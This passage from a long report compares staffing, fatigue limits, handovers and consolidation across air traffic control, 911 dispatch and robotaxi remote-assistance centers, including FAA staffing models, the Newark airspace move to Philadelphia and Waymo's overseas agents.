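A shortage of people explains only part of controllers' overtime. At 71 facilities, traffic fell and staffing improved between 2019 and 2024, yet overtime per controller rose by 82%. The tower in Columbus, Ohio, scheduled 26 or 27 people a day when the FAA's software recommended 18 to 22, and controllers complained of compulsory six-day weeks with "nothing to do". A robot company with rising overtime should therefore check its schedules before concluding that it needs more people.

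The FAA found more than 4,000 violations of its fatigue rules in the schedules that facilities published for 2024. Most facilities use scheduling software that blocks only a few kinds of violation. A robot operations center could avoid many of these violations with software that blocks any shift with too little rest before it. The software could also check the hours people actually worked, since a surge can keep them past the end of a legal shift.

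### The supervisor without a break

On the night of the Washington midair collision, the tower supervisor was responsible for his controllers' breaks, but the FAA was not required to give him one. The union agreement covers people who control traffic, not their supervisors. Wilson reported that he had been working more than four hours, including more than two at the supervisor's position.

The NTSB concluded that the supervisor's hours had probably made him less alert and less able to judge the risks in the room. It inferred this from the hours alone, because nobody had tested him. Even if the agreement had covered him, the wording "should not be required" would have allowed a longer stint. KEYT reports that the board has since recommended time limits for supervisors.

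A time limit could easily miss the shift lead in a robot operations center in the same way. Leads often take no requests, so a limit that counts only time spent on requests would never apply to them. The limit has to include their hours at the desk, and someone else has to be qualified to take over.

### Dispatchers on twelve-hour shifts

No federal rule limits how many hours in a row a US emergency dispatcher may work. The Fair Labor Standards Act, the main federal law on working hours, requires extra pay for overtime but doesn't cap an adult's hours. Some union contracts and local policies set limits that vary by center.

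Many dispatch centers use twelve-hour shifts. Compared with six-hour shifts, these give people more days off and halve the number of daily handovers at a 24-hour position. They also leave little margin when a colleague doesn't turn up. If a manager makes someone stay four extra hours, that person has eight hours to commute, eat and sleep before the same shift starts again, while air traffic controllers would get at least ten.

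Research on dispatchers has focused more on trauma than on working hours. In 2015, the psychologists Michelle Lilly and Christy Allen published a survey of 808 US call-takers and dispatchers. About a quarter reported symptoms consistent with post-traumatic stress disorder. People with symptoms may have been more likely to respond, and the survey can't separate the effect of distressing calls from that of long shifts.

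Better evidence on shift length comes from a natural gas utility's control room, where Roger Rosa and Michael Bonnet tested workers before and after a move from eight-hour to twelve-hour shifts. Ten months after the change, the workers were less alert, performed worse on tests and slept less on workdays. Gas controllers don't take emergency calls, but they also watch screens through the night for problems.

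### Handing over a position

Every break for a controller requires a handover, known as a position relief briefing. The FAA's handbook for controllers divides it into four steps:

1. The incoming controller reads the status display, which covers matters such as weather, closed runways and broken equipment, then listens to the radio and watches the traffic.
2. The outgoing controller goes through a checklist aloud, then describes the traffic, including instructions that pilots haven't yet carried out. The incoming controller asks questions.
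3. The incoming controller states that they have the position, and the outgoing controller releases it. Until that moment, the outgoing controller is responsible for every aircraft.
4. The outgoing controller stays to check the briefing against the checklist, corrects anything they left out, and watches whether the new controller needs help before signing off.

Reviews of controller errors have often found that errors cluster soon after a handover. The incoming controller has watched the traffic for only a few minutes and may not know about a promise made to a pilot or a plan the outgoing controller never passed on. The outgoing controller may also describe a problem as solved after doing only part of the work.

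Part of the cluster of errors in the first half hour may arise because controllers spend more of their working time there. Suppose stints of 30, 60, 90 and 120 minutes are equally common. Every stint has a first half hour but only a quarter of them have a fourth, so 40% of all working time falls in the first half hour. If controllers made mistakes at a constant rate, 40% of their mistakes would fall there too. A center therefore needs to compare errors per hour worked rather than raw counts.

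The same risk limits how far shorter stints can help. Replacing people every hour instead of every two hours doubles the number of handovers, and the harm from those could outweigh the benefit of the rest. For robots, the balance depends on how the center divides the work:

| Step | Operator with assigned robots | Operator serving a queue |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | Watches the robots for a few minutes | Reads the log of outages and new procedures |
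| Briefing | Covers each stopped robot and any promise to riders or police | Covers only unfinished cases |
| Transfer | Takes over named robots, aloud and in the software | Starts accepting new requests |
| Review | Outgoing operator stays and watches | Usually unnecessary |

Frequent breaks cause little disruption when operators work from a queue, because they can finish one request before leaving. They cause more when a case outlasts the operator's stint, for example when a firefighter has asked for a car to stay where it is and the operator has agreed. The operator has to note this agreement in the case record, because the next operator may otherwise see a stopped car with a clear road ahead and tell it to go.

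A whole team also has to hand over at the end of a shift. Rudin and colleagues recommend a spoken debrief and a single log of events and unfinished tasks, kept by a shift manager. They cite space shuttle mission control, which scheduled an hour for each change. Incoming support staff briefed the incoming front-room controllers over a voice loop, which tested the support staff's understanding and let others correct them. For vehicle centers, Rudin and colleagues suggest having floating staff cover the work during the handover. The FAA's *Watch Coverage-Flight Service Stations* tells managers to overlap shifts as far as possible so that most briefings fit into normal hours. A full hour of overlap between three eight-hour shifts would add 12.5% to the paid hours, while ten minutes would add about 2%. Ten minutes is probably enough for a robot center on a quiet night, but not during a blackout.

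### Remote operators' hours

Truck drivers in the United States may drive up to 11 hours within a 14-hour period, after at least 10 hours off. In 2023, the federal agency that regulates trucking asked the public how far such limits should apply to a remote assistant who never takes control of the truck. The case for limits is that a tired assistant can approve a bad maneuver from a desk. But an 11-hour limit meant for driving one vehicle is a poor guide for an assistant who may look at a new scene every minute.

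Little public information exists on how long robot companies keep people at a console. Rudin and colleagues describe ways to staff a center around the clock, including a "follow the sun" model in which teams in different time zones each work during their own daytime. In their example, teams start at 9 a.m. in California and in London. With eight-hour shifts, they would leave a gap from 5 p.m. to 1 a.m. in California, which includes the evening, a busy time for robotaxi companies. A third team in East Asia or the Pacific would be needed to cover the gap without night work.

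Time limits are among the easiest aviation rules to transfer, because a center needs only a clock to apply them. Choosing the right limit is harder. An operator who gets six three-minute requests an hour spends 84 minutes of a two-hour stint waiting. In the center with 17 agents and 1,660 short requests an hour, each agent answers about 195 requests in the same two hours. A two-hour limit would apply equally to both, though the first is likely to lose focus and the second to become exhausted.

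Experiments suggest that two hours is too long for passive monitoring. In 2018, Eric Greenlee and colleagues had people monitor a simulated automated car and look out for hazards for 40 minutes. Participants missed more hazards and reacted more slowly as the drive went on. In a four-hour test in 2013, Cummings and her colleagues had people supervise several simulated unmanned vehicles that needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted for almost half the time. Yet four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the test, and one did well by switching his attention back to the screen at intervals. When software announces each request, as in a queue, distraction between requests may do little harm, provided the operator can refocus quickly.

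A company can test stint lengths on its own staff by randomly assigning stints of 45, 90 and 120 minutes, mixing in old requests with known answers, and comparing speed and accuracy early and late in each stint. If agents get 2% of these test requests wrong when fresh, detecting a rise to 4% takes about 1,140 test requests from each period. With 70 agents on duty and one test request per agent per hour, this would take a few days. With five on duty, it would take at least 19 days, and longer in practice, because repeated answers from the same few people provide less information than answers from many. The test should also run at night, since a stint length that works at 2 p.m. may be too long at 4 a.m.

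## From open positions to a payroll

Because people need breaks, rest and leave, a center has to employ several people for every seat it keeps filled. The FAA publishes much of its arithmetic for converting open positions into a headcount. In May 2026, it cut its target for certified controllers from 14,633 to 12,563, mainly by assuming that each controller has more time available to work traffic. A robot company can use the same method to plan its payroll, and outsiders can use it to check the company's staffing claims.

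### From traffic to a target

The FAA's model starts with a year of traffic at each of its 313 facilities. As the National Academies describe it, software estimates how long an experienced controller would need for each task, then works out how many positions the facility must open in every 15-minute period. Next, it covers those positions with eight-hour shifts that include two 15-minute breaks, a half-hour meal and no stint longer than two hours. The result is the number of controllers who must come to work each day.

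The FAA plots that number against traffic for all 365 days, fits a straight line, and uses the line to find the staffing needed on the 90th-percentile day, which is busier than about nine days in ten. For later years, it uses the same line with forecast traffic.

The last step is the availability factor, the multiplier that turns required on-duty coverage into the number of people to employ:

Availability factor = (paid hours ÷ available hours) × (7 ÷ 5)

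The FAA pays a full-time controller for 2,087 hours a year. It subtracts 357 hours for leave and other time not worked, and 128 for training, meetings and other duties away from traffic, which leaves 1,602. Dividing 2,087 by 1,602 gives 1.30. Multiplying by 7 ÷ 5, because the facility is open seven days a week and a controller works five, gives 1.82. A facility that needs 30 controllers on its busy day therefore needs to employ 55.

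This method can give too low a number, so the FAA also runs two others and takes the highest result. One sets a minimum crew for small facilities. The other, added in 2017, is meant to keep controllers to an average of no more than five hours on position per shift. It divides a facility's yearly hours on position by 1,040 (5 hours a shift times 208 shifts a year), so a facility with 52,000 position hours would need 50 controllers. In the 2024 plan, the five-hour method produced a higher number than the busy-day method at 38% of facilities. It has added about 500 controllers to the national target.

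To decide how many controllers to hire, the FAA starts with its staffing target, subtracts the controllers it already has, and adds those it expects to lose, according to the National Academies. It has to do this years ahead because new hires commonly take two to three years or longer to certify.

### A second model, built with the union

In 2012, the FAA and the controllers' union, NATCA, set up a working group to decide where to send new hires and transfers. By 2016, the group had its own staffing model. Each facility's manager and union representative list the positions they need to open in each half hour of a typical busy day, and their answers are checked against past records. The model divides the total position hours by eight and multiplies by 1.3 to cover breaks. A facility with 28.5 position hours needs 4.63 controllers, rounded up to five.

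The model then applies its own availability factor, which allows more time for leave and other duties:

| Hours a year per controller | FAA model | Model built with the union |
|---|---|---|
| Paid | 2,087 | 2,087 |
| Leave and other time not worked | 357 | 384 |
| Training, meetings and other duties | 128 | 336 |
| Available for traffic shifts, including breaks | 1,602 | 1,367 |
| Availability factor | 1.82 | 2.14 |

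For 2024, the FAA's model gave a target of 12,242 controllers and the union-built model gave 14,633. Dividing each target by its model's factor gives 6,727 and 6,838 controllers on a busy day, a difference of less than 2%. The comparison is rough because the FAA's numbers for 119 facilities came from the five-hour method, which doesn't use the factor. Still, the two sides seem to agree closely on how many people have to come to work, but they disagree about how much of the year those people spend on other things.

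Other duties account for almost 90% of the gap in available hours. The FAA's timekeeping records show 200 hours of these duties a year, and its model assumes that controllers can fit 72 of those hours into quiet periods. The union-built model counts 336 hours and sets aside time for all of them, including 95 for helping to train others, 79 for the controller's own training, and 75 for team meetings and reviews. Many of these hours are based on agency orders and labor agreements rather than timekeeping records.

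The National Academies concluded that the FAA's estimate of time for training and other duties is probably too low, that the union-built estimate is probably too high, and that nobody knows the right number. The FAA's timekeeping system puts unclassified hours in a default category, so it misses some training. It also has no record of training that short-staffed facilities skipped. The committee couldn't confirm the union-built figures, and it thought it unrealistic to assume that controllers never do other duties in quiet periods.

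Both models use a single factor for the whole country, which is a weakness. The Anchorage radar center and the Miami tower had similar FAA staffing targets, 92 and 98, but Miami handled almost three times as many operations over the year. Anchorage probably has more slow days for training.

### What the 2026 plan changed

FAA's *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026* sets the new target of 12,563 and describes the factor as reduced from 2.14 to 1.87. At the old factor, the new target would be:

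12,563 ÷ 1.87 × 2.14 = 14,377

On this calculation, the factor accounts for 1,814 of the 2,070 positions cut, or 88%. But the FAA also changed models rather than just lowering one input. The earlier target of 14,633 came from the union-built model, whose targets the agency had printed in *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2025–2028*. The new plan returns to the FAA's own approach, which previously used a factor of 1.82. Raising that factor to 1.87 increases the FAA model's 2024 target from 12,242 to 12,578, which is 15 more than the new target. This is consistent with a return to the old model with a slightly larger allowance for time away from traffic, though some of the closeness may be luck, since traffic forecasts also changed and many facilities don't use the factor.

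The FAA's plan doesn't list the hours behind 1.87, but the formula implies about 1,562 available hours a year for each controller. That is 40 fewer than in the FAA's old model, which leaves roughly one more working week for leave, training and other duties. The union-built model leaves nearly five weeks more than the new figure does.

The cut also didn't reduce planned hiring. Both plans call for 2,200 new controllers in fiscal 2026, 2,300 in 2027 and 2,400 in 2028, because training capacity is the main limit. *Did Trump's FAA slash the staffing target for air traffic control?* (Tuquero, 2026) quotes Michael McCormick, who helped develop the union-built model, as saying the FAA needs to hire over 2,000 controllers a year for at least three years whichever model it uses.

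The new target does change how large the shortage looks. In September 2025, the FAA had 10,693 fully certified controllers and another 1,001 who had certified at one facility and were retraining at a new one:

| Who counts | Short of 14,633 | Short of 12,563 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully certified controllers only | 3,940 | 1,870 |
| Those retraining after a move as well | 2,939 | 869 |

The same workforce is therefore 7% to 27% below its target. The FAA forecasts that it will still be 191 people below the new target in 2028, even counting those who are retraining.

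### Whether the model caused the shortage

Long before the new plan, NATCA's *National Academies of Sciences Report Doubles Down on Failed Controller Staffing Model* (2025) called the FAA's model "the root cause of the staffing crisis". In May 2026, the union told Tuquero that it had no part in the plan and was surprised that the FAA had based the plan on the National Academies' review.

The best evidence against the union's charge is that the FAA didn't follow its model, so a higher target would not have fixed its hiring shortfall or its uneven staffing. From 2013 to 2023, the FAA hired only about two-thirds of the controllers the model called for, partly because of budget cuts, government shutdowns and the pandemic, the National Academies found. It also had many controllers in the wrong places. About 30% of facilities were more than 10% below their targets, and about 30% were more than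 10% above. Of the 218 controllers a year who transferred out of overstaffed facilities, only 45 went to understaffed ones.

NATCA has a stronger case on the data. It objected in 2024 that the FAA's finance office relied only on flawed timekeeping records. The National Academies agreed that the records were incomplete, and heard that some facilities had rushed or skipped training. If a facility skips training because it is short of people, its records show fewer training hours. Those records help justify a lower staffing target, which can make the shortage look smaller than it is.

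The union-built model can err in the other direction and set the staffing target too high. It bases the time controllers spend training others on the number of trainees in one year. A burst of hiring would raise those hours, which would raise the factor and then the target. The higher target would call for more hiring, even if traffic stayed the same.

Neither model has been validated against results. The National Academies wanted to compare close calls at well-staffed and understaffed facilities but didn't have the FAA's confidential safety data. They recommended keeping the FAA's model, because it can forecast, and adjusting it with a structured facility survey like the one in the union-built model. This is a reasonable way to plan, but it doesn't establish that 12,563 controllers are enough.

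### Four hours on position

The FAA's main argument for needing fewer people is that its controllers could spend more of each shift working traffic. Average time on position, the time a controller spends working traffic, fell from 4.68 hours per eight-hour shift in 2008 to 4.01 in 2025. Over the same period, other duties rose from 0.91 to 1.20 hours, and time when a controller was available but had neither kind of work rose from 1.91 to 2.30.

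The FAA says that better scheduling could raise the average above five hours, which would have the same effect as meeting its target. Going from 4.01 to five hours would let 11,000 controllers do the work of about 13,700, and 4.6 hours would be enough to close the gap. Some towers, such as Columbus, schedule more people than they need, which is evidence that better scheduling could provide some of the extra hours.

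Controllers can spend more time working traffic only when more positions need to be open. Suppose a tower opens six positions from 6 a.m. to 10 a.m. and again from 6 p.m. to 10 p.m., with two positions open in between. That makes 64 position hours. If two crews of seven work eight-hour shifts, each controller averages 4.6 hours on position. Adding one spare person per crew to cover sickness or training lowers the average to 4.0. The tower isn't badly scheduled, though it could raise the average by using shifts of different lengths or giving up the spare people.

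In the FAA's traditional model, five hours is also the most that controllers should average over a year. A higher goal would exceed that limit, and it is unclear from the plan whether the limit still applies.

The three averages for 2025 also don't fit in an eight-hour shift. They add up to 7.5 hours, and the FAA notes that they leave out an hour for lunch and breaks, so at least one category must overlap with the breaks or include time beyond the shift.

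### Who is on the roster, and who is in the room

The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2018, and again in 2023, that the FAA had no standard tool for scheduling controllers efficiently. The FAA had bought a scheduling tool in 2010 and tried it at two radar centers, according to the National Academies. It made many changes in response to 264 requests, but a joint working group with the controllers' union wanted many more, and the FAA gave up on using the tool at facilities in 2017. The union had complained of bugs and of the two weeks managers needed to learn it. Facility managers still do scheduling and timekeeping by hand.

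The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, told the FAA to set measurable goals for hiring and training controllers, and to use its own data to decide what to improve (AIN, 2025). Without such goals, the FAA can meet a hiring target and still not produce enough certified controllers.

A headcount can also give the wrong impression of one facility. The Washington National tower had a target of 30. It had 26 fully certified controllers, seven who were retraining after a move, and three new trainees. It was four short if only certified controllers counted, and six over if all 36 people did. Trainees can work only the positions they have already qualified on, so the first count understates what the tower can do and the second overstates it. The FAA plans to count each trainee as a fraction of a certified controller, but it doesn't give the fractions in its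 plan.

Even a certified controller on the schedule may not be in the building, as the reported early departures at LaGuardia suggest. If a manager records a full shift for someone who left an hour early, that hour would probably count by default as available time. Some of the 2.3 hours the FAA hopes to use better may therefore be time when the controller had gone home. No published figure shows how often this happens. Badge or login times would show actual attendance, which a roster does not record.

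### The relief factor in emergency centers

Emergency centers make the same calculation in one step. In APCO's RETAINS method, a center calculates how many hours a year an average employee can spend at a console. Dividing the hours a seat is open each year by that number gives the shift relief factor, the number of employees needed per seat.

Suppose a center pays a call-taker for 2,080 hours a year. Leave and holidays take 280 hours, training 40 and paid breaks 110, which leaves 1,650. A seat staffed around the clock needs 8,760 hours a year, so the staffing factor is 8,760 ÷ 1,650, or about 5.3 people per seat. The method then adds staff for turnover, because a center is always waiting for some replacements to finish training.

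The relief factor converts a seat open around the clock into employees, while the FAA's availability factor converts only one day's shifts into employees. A control position open around the clock takes three shifts a day, multiplied by 1.3 for breaks and by the availability factor of 1.87, or 7.3 controllers. A manager who multiplied seats by 1.87 alone would hire about a quarter of the people needed.

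Many centers can't fill the jobs they have. A survey by two emergency communications associations found that about one job in four was vacant on average between 2019 and 2022. In the example, a center with a quarter of its jobs vacant would have about four people per seat instead of 5.3. Each person would have to spend 2,200 hours a year at the console, 550 more than planned, or the center would have to leave seats empty.

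A vacancy rate is the share of budgeted jobs that are unfilled, but the budget may include fewer jobs than the work requires. A county that budgets for four people per seat and employs all four reports no vacancies, even though it is as short of staff as the center in the example.

### Seventy seats around the clock

Suppose a robot company keeps 70 operator seats filled day and night. With the FAA's 2026 factor and the union-built model's allowance for breaks, the calculation is:

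1. 70 seats × 24 hours = 1,680 seat hours a day
2. 1,680 ÷ 8 = 210 shifts a day
3. 210 × 1.3 for breaks = 273 people at work each day
4. 273 × 1.87 = 510.5, or 511 employees

This is 7.3 employees per seat. The factors describe US air traffic controllers, and a robot company would have to put in its own figures for leave, training and breaks. The result also depends on what the company means by 70:

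| Assumption | Employees |
|---|---|
| 70 people at work, including those on a break | 393 |
| 70 seats always filled | 511 |
| 70 seats for 16 hours and 40 for the other eight | 438 |
| 70 seats always filled, with the union-built factor of 2.14 | 585 |
| 70 seats always filled, and one employee in ten still in training | 568 |

The first two rows differ by 118 people. Waymo's statement that it has about 70 agents on duty at any given time could describe either row.

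A company whose operators serve a queue should base the number of seats on the expected requests in each hour. It could copy the FAA and plan for its 90th-percentile day, but it would be short-staffed on about 36 days a year and would have to take vehicles off the road on those days, as the FAA delays flights.

### Checking a company's claim

Two numbers are enough for a first check. If the company with 70 seats employs 350 certified operators, they can fill about 48 seats on average under the same factors. To fill all 70, each would have to spend about 1,750 hours a year in the seat instead of 1,200. The company may have an innocent explanation, such as shorter breaks or little training, or it may rely on overtime. It may also leave seats empty at night. An outsider would need records to know which:

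| Claim | Record needed | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| 70 operators on duty | Console logins for every minute of a year | Whether 70 is an average, a minimum or a peak, and whether it includes breaks |
| 511 employees | Payrolls of the company and its contractors, with each person's certifications | Trainees, supervisors, and people who also do other jobs |
| Normal working hours | Paid hours, overtime, leave and training | Whether the company fills its seats by cancelling leave or skipping training |
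| Enough staff for the fleet | Requests, withdrawn requests and waiting times by hour | Whether 70 operators can keep up |

Companies disclose very little of this. Even Waymo, which gave Senator Markey the most specific staffing figure, has not published its staffing by hour. Companies have a commercial reason to withhold their request rates, which could show competitors how well their software drives. An independent auditor could examine the records in confidence and publish only the results, such as the lowest number of operators logged in during any hour and the share of requests answered in time.

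The auditor would need to choose the dates, because a company that knows which week will be audited can cancel leave and postpone training to fill every seat. Login records for a whole year are harder to manipulate, especially if the auditor compares them with the times at which operators answered requests, since a console can stay logged in after its operator has gone home.

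## Moving the work to fewer and more distant centers

A seat staffed around the clock takes roughly five to seven employees, so an agency can save a lot by needing fewer seats or by moving them somewhere cheaper. Police and fire departments have merged 911 centers partly for this reason, and the FAA has moved air traffic work between cities to find enough controllers. Waymo has about half of its remote agents in the Philippines. Distance adds network delay, which is easy to measure, but it is harder to tell what a center loses when its staff don't know the place they serve.

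### What merged 911 centers save

A large center needs fewer spare people for busy moments than several small ones combined, and it can run with one phone system and one set of managers. IAED Journal's *The Consolidation Question* gives the example of a small town that could do without a director and one or two assistant directors by joining another center.

Some cities and counties merge their emergency dispatch centers, either by combining police and fire or by combining neighboring towns. Tucson, Arizona, combined police and fire communications in 2018, and hold times for 911 calls to police have since fallen by three-fourths, the Arizona Daily Star reports. But the city also upgraded its dispatch technology and gave police operators a standard set of questions, so the merger may explain only part of the improvement.

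DuPage County, Illinois, consolidated 22 dispatch centers into two. RapidSOS's *How Linda Zerwin Consolidated 22 Dispatch Centers into 2*, a page from a company that sells software to 911 centers, claims that this saved $10 million and cut fire response times from 50 to 15 seconds. Those times must refer to a step inside the center, because a fire engine could not reach a fire in 15 seconds. The saving is hard to judge without knowing how many years it covers.

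Both cases compare a place before and after a merger, and controlled studies of merged centers are hard to find. Faster call answering also doesn't show whether crews go to the wrong address more or less often.

Merging centers doesn't always save money. Fuentes, writing for the city managers' association ICMA, warns that centers without a common radio, phone and dispatch system will probably have to buy one and train everyone to use it. Local dispatchers may also monitor a jail, greet visitors or handle warrants. Suppose two towns each staff two seats around the clock, at 5.3 employees per seat. A merged center with three seats would need 16 people instead of 21, but if one town then had to hire five people to watch its jail day and night, the merger would not reduce total staffing. APCO International's *Comm Center Mergers* warns that a merger may also just move costs from a town's budget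 to the county's.

England had a much more expensive failure. In 2004, the government began a project to replace 46 local fire control rooms with nine regional centers. It cancelled the project in December 2010 after long delays to the shared computer system. By then, most of the new buildings were finished. The National Audit Office calculated that the government had wasted at least £469 million.

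Centers may merge to improve coordination as well as to save money. A consultant studied three understaffed centers in and around Cedar Rapids, Iowa, two of them at risk of flooding. The Gazette reports that the consultant found dispatchers in separate rooms had to coordinate by phone, intercom and radio, which made emergencies involving several agencies harder to follow. Working in a single room would make this easier, but the merged center would need a backup site.

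### What a local dispatcher knows

| Local knowledge | What can replace it | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| "The old mill" is now an apartment building | The phone's location and a list of place names | Names that nobody has recorded |
| Two towns each have an Oak Street | Software that makes the call-taker choose the town | The right answer, if the caller doesn't know the town |
| Fire engines can't fit under one bridge | A map with height limits | A gate that someone locked this morning |
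| A regular caller often falls and says he is fine | Notes on earlier calls from the address | Whether he sounds different today |

Automatic location has replaced the most urgent part of this knowledge, but not all of it. US rules require the national wireless carriers to locate 80% of mobile 911 calls to within 50 meters or supply a street address. A circle with that radius covers nearly two acres, which can include several apartment buildings or both sides of a divided highway. The call-taker still has to ask which building or direction, and callers aren't always at the scene.

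Merging centers also makes some addresses ambiguous. If five towns each have a Main Street, dispatchers at a merged center have to ask nearly every time which one a caller means, which dispatchers at separate centers rarely need to do.

A new center that hires dispatchers from the centers it replaces keeps much of their knowledge at first. The loss may appear only when they retire, years after anyone has compared response times before and after the merger.

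### Certification limits pooling

Air traffic control has consolidated a lot of equipment. Controllers who handle aircraft climbing and descending around airports use radar, often in a center that serves several airports. According to the National Academies, the center near Seattle covers 4,800 square miles and 52 airports, large and small.

Controllers who share a building are not interchangeable. A fully certified controller who transfers to another facility has to certify again there, because the routes, altitudes, radio frequencies and agreements with neighboring facilities are different. The FAA's target for reaching full certification ranges from 1.5 years at the least demanding facilities to 2.5 years at the busiest towers and approach centers, and is three years at en route centers. Large approach centers also divide their airspace into areas, and controllers normally certify in only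 one, so two short-staffed areas in the same room may be unable to lend each other anyone.

In a remote tower, cameras and screens replace the view from the window. Controllers in Sundsvall, Sweden, began directing traffic at Örnsköldsvik's airport this way in 2015. Several small airports can share such a center, but sharing a controller is a bigger change. European researchers have tested having one controller handle two small airports at once, and later three, mostly in simulations with light traffic. These trials support a limit of two or three quiet airports per controller, as long as someone can take over one of them when flights coincide. London City Airport, which is much busier, has its own controllers in its remote tower in Hampshire.

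### Newark's airspace moves to Philadelphia

In July 2024, the FAA moved control of the airspace around Newark from the New York approach center in Westbury, Long Island, to Philadelphia. Westbury had missed its staffing targets for years. In an earlier audit, the Transportation Department's inspector general (DOT OIG) had found that 20 of 26 critical facilities, including Westbury, were below the FAA's 85% staffing threshold. The FAA (2025) also cited a low success rate among Westbury's trainees and, according to Newsday, argued that living near Philadelphia would be cheaper for controllers.

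The plan depended on controllers who already knew Newark's airspace, because anyone else would need to certify on it. *Transportation Department watchdog cites failures in Long Island air traffic controller transfers* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on the inspector general's audit of the move. Only seven controllers volunteered, even with incentives that reached $100,000 for some. The FAA sent forced reassignment notices to 17 others, and in the end 12 moved. By October 2025, six of them had retired or left. Philadelphia is now nearly 50% below its staffing targets, and Westbury is also still understaffed.

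The project cost nearly $40 million for equipment and facilities, and the inspector general expects personnel costs to exceed $30 million. In May 2025, the FAA described a "healthy pipeline" of trainees, with 22 certified controllers on the Newark team and 21 controllers and supervisors in training. Ten of the 21 could already work at least one position alone, but the audit suggests that trainees didn't replace departing staff quickly enough.

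The system that processes Newark's radar data stayed in New York, and telecommunications lines carried the data to Philadelphia. On 28 April 2025, a burnt copper wire caused controllers in Philadelphia to lose radar and radio contact for about 90 seconds, according to AIN (2025). On 9 May, the main and backup lines both failed, again for about 90 seconds. An aircraft flying at 250 knots covers more than six nautical miles in that time. On 19 May, controllers lost their radio frequencies for about two seconds.

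In an interview published by Michigan Public, a Philadelphia controller told NPR that earlier outages had shown that the equipment was unreliable. After a wire failed in April, some controllers took time off to recover from the stress, which made the staffing shortage worse. The FAA said it couldn't quickly replace them.

| Problem | Cause apart from the move | What the move added |
|---|---|---|
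| Loss of radar and radio | Old copper lines and a backup that also failed | Newark's controllers depended on data sent from New York |
| Too few controllers | Years of shortages at Westbury | Half of the transferred controllers left, and both centers are short |
| Flight limits at Newark | Runway construction and congestion | Low staffing in Philadelphia kept the limits necessary |

The inspector general drew no clear link between the move and the two 90-second outages, but found that telecommunications outages at Philadelphia rose by 28% after it. That percentage is hard to interpret without the number and length of the outages, since two seconds of lost radio and 90 seconds of lost radar each count as one outage. The line to Philadelphia failed because of old equipment, and Newark's controllers depended on that line because of the move. If they had stayed in New York, the fault would not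 have blanked their screens, though other old equipment might have failed instead.

The FAA responded with three new high-bandwidth lines, fiber-optic cable in place of copper, and a temporary backup system. It also planned a radar-processing hub in Philadelphia to give controllers there a local feed. The U.S. Department of Transportation expected the hub to be ready by the end of summer 2025. The new lines make a failure less likely, while the hub removes the dependence on New York. It would have been safer to build the hub before moving the controllers.

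Replacing cables can introduce new faults. The FAA is replacing copper wires from the 1960s with fiber across the country, according to GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026). On 13 November 2026, work on a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, disrupted radar and communications feeds across much of the United States, and the FAA stopped departures nationwide for about four hours. The contractor, L3Harris, blamed incompatible routers and said a recent change from copper to fiber had made the problem worse, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. Any center that works through a distant network can fail in this way, whether or not its staff have moved.

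Laura Gillen, a member of Congress from Long Island, objected that the separated controllers would have to pick up a phone to coordinate. "That is precious seconds that could cost lives," she told CBS News. The Iowa consultant used much the same argument in favor of merging. A merger helps coordination only if it brings together people who need to work with each other. Newark's controllers moved to a larger building in Philadelphia but left the colleagues who handle Kennedy and LaGuardia, whose traffic is much closer to theirs.

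### Waymo's agents in the Philippines

Waymo runs remote assistance from Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, disclosed the use of agents in the Philippines at a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026. Changing Lanes, a newsletter that defends the practice, quotes Senator Markey as calling it "completely unacceptable", as both a safety issue and a national security risk.

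Markey's staff later compared the network delays that companies reported. These are one-way times between vehicle and center, in thousandths of a second:

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case, where given |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centers | 150 (median) | |
| Waymo, centers abroad | 250 (median) | |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 | 500 |
| Nuro | 200 | |
| Motional | 300 from the vehicle, 80 back to it | |
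| Zoox | | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not given | Not given |

Senator Edward J. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but notes that nobody has set a comparable limit for remote assistance. It also rejects Waymo's argument that network quality matters more than distance. Distance does matter, since a signal in optical fiber takes at least 56 milliseconds to travel from San Francisco to Manila, about half the gap between Waymo's two median delays.

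For advice to a stopped car, however, the extra delay is small. A picture that reaches the agent 250 milliseconds late shows a car passing at 30 mph about 11 feet behind its true position, compared with 7 feet at 150 milliseconds. If the agent takes five seconds to decide, the answer arrives 5.5 seconds after the camera captures the scene when the agent is abroad, and 5.3 seconds after when the agent is domestic. The scene can change during either wait, so the car has to check that the advice is still safe. Half of all messages take longer than the median, so a company should also publish the delay that 99% of them stay within, and what its cars do when a message exceeds that limit.

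The objection about licenses is harder to dismiss. Waymo requires its agents in the Philippines to hold a local driver's license but not a US one. In a reply quoted by The Verge, Waymo's Ryan McNamara said that overseas agents receive extensive training, "are trained on local road rules" and never drive the cars remotely. Waymo also checks agents' driving and criminal records and tests them for drugs. A US license would show that an agent had passed one state's exam, but agents may serve cities in several states. Testing agents on each city's rules would address the concern more directly, though it would not replace years of seeing American school buses and road signs.

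The remote agent involved when a Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin was in Michigan, so the case isn't evidence that advice from abroad is worse. Markey's office cites the case and asks whether the agent had a US license or was looking at delayed video. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), Koopman asks the more useful question of whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. Waymo could help answer this by giving agents in the US and abroad the same recorded scenes and publishing their error rates.

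Such a test wouldn't settle the security objection. Senator Markey's office warns that foreign laws, rather than US cybersecurity and data-protection rules, may govern a center abroad. US investigators may also find it harder to inspect that center or question its staff. In March 2026, Markey announced plans for legislation on where agents work, network delay, qualifications and reporting.

### What a robot's map can hold

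Companies can also lose local knowledge without sending work abroad. May Mobility stated in its reply to Markey that all of its agents work in Ann Arbor, Michigan, although the company has run more than 20 deployments. Rudin and colleagues warn that operators trained for one service area are harder to move to another site, because they have to learn the new area and sometimes new software. If a company certifies each agent for only one city, a large center is divided into several small pools of agents.

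An agent should need far less time than a controller to learn a new area, since the car does the driving and sends its exact position. Rudin and colleagues suggest interactive maps, automatic summaries of local incidents, and briefings by experienced local staff. The briefings matter because a map holds some kinds of knowledge better than others:

| Local knowledge | How well a map can hold it |
|---|---|
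| Low bridges, private roads, school-zone hours | Well, if someone keeps it current |
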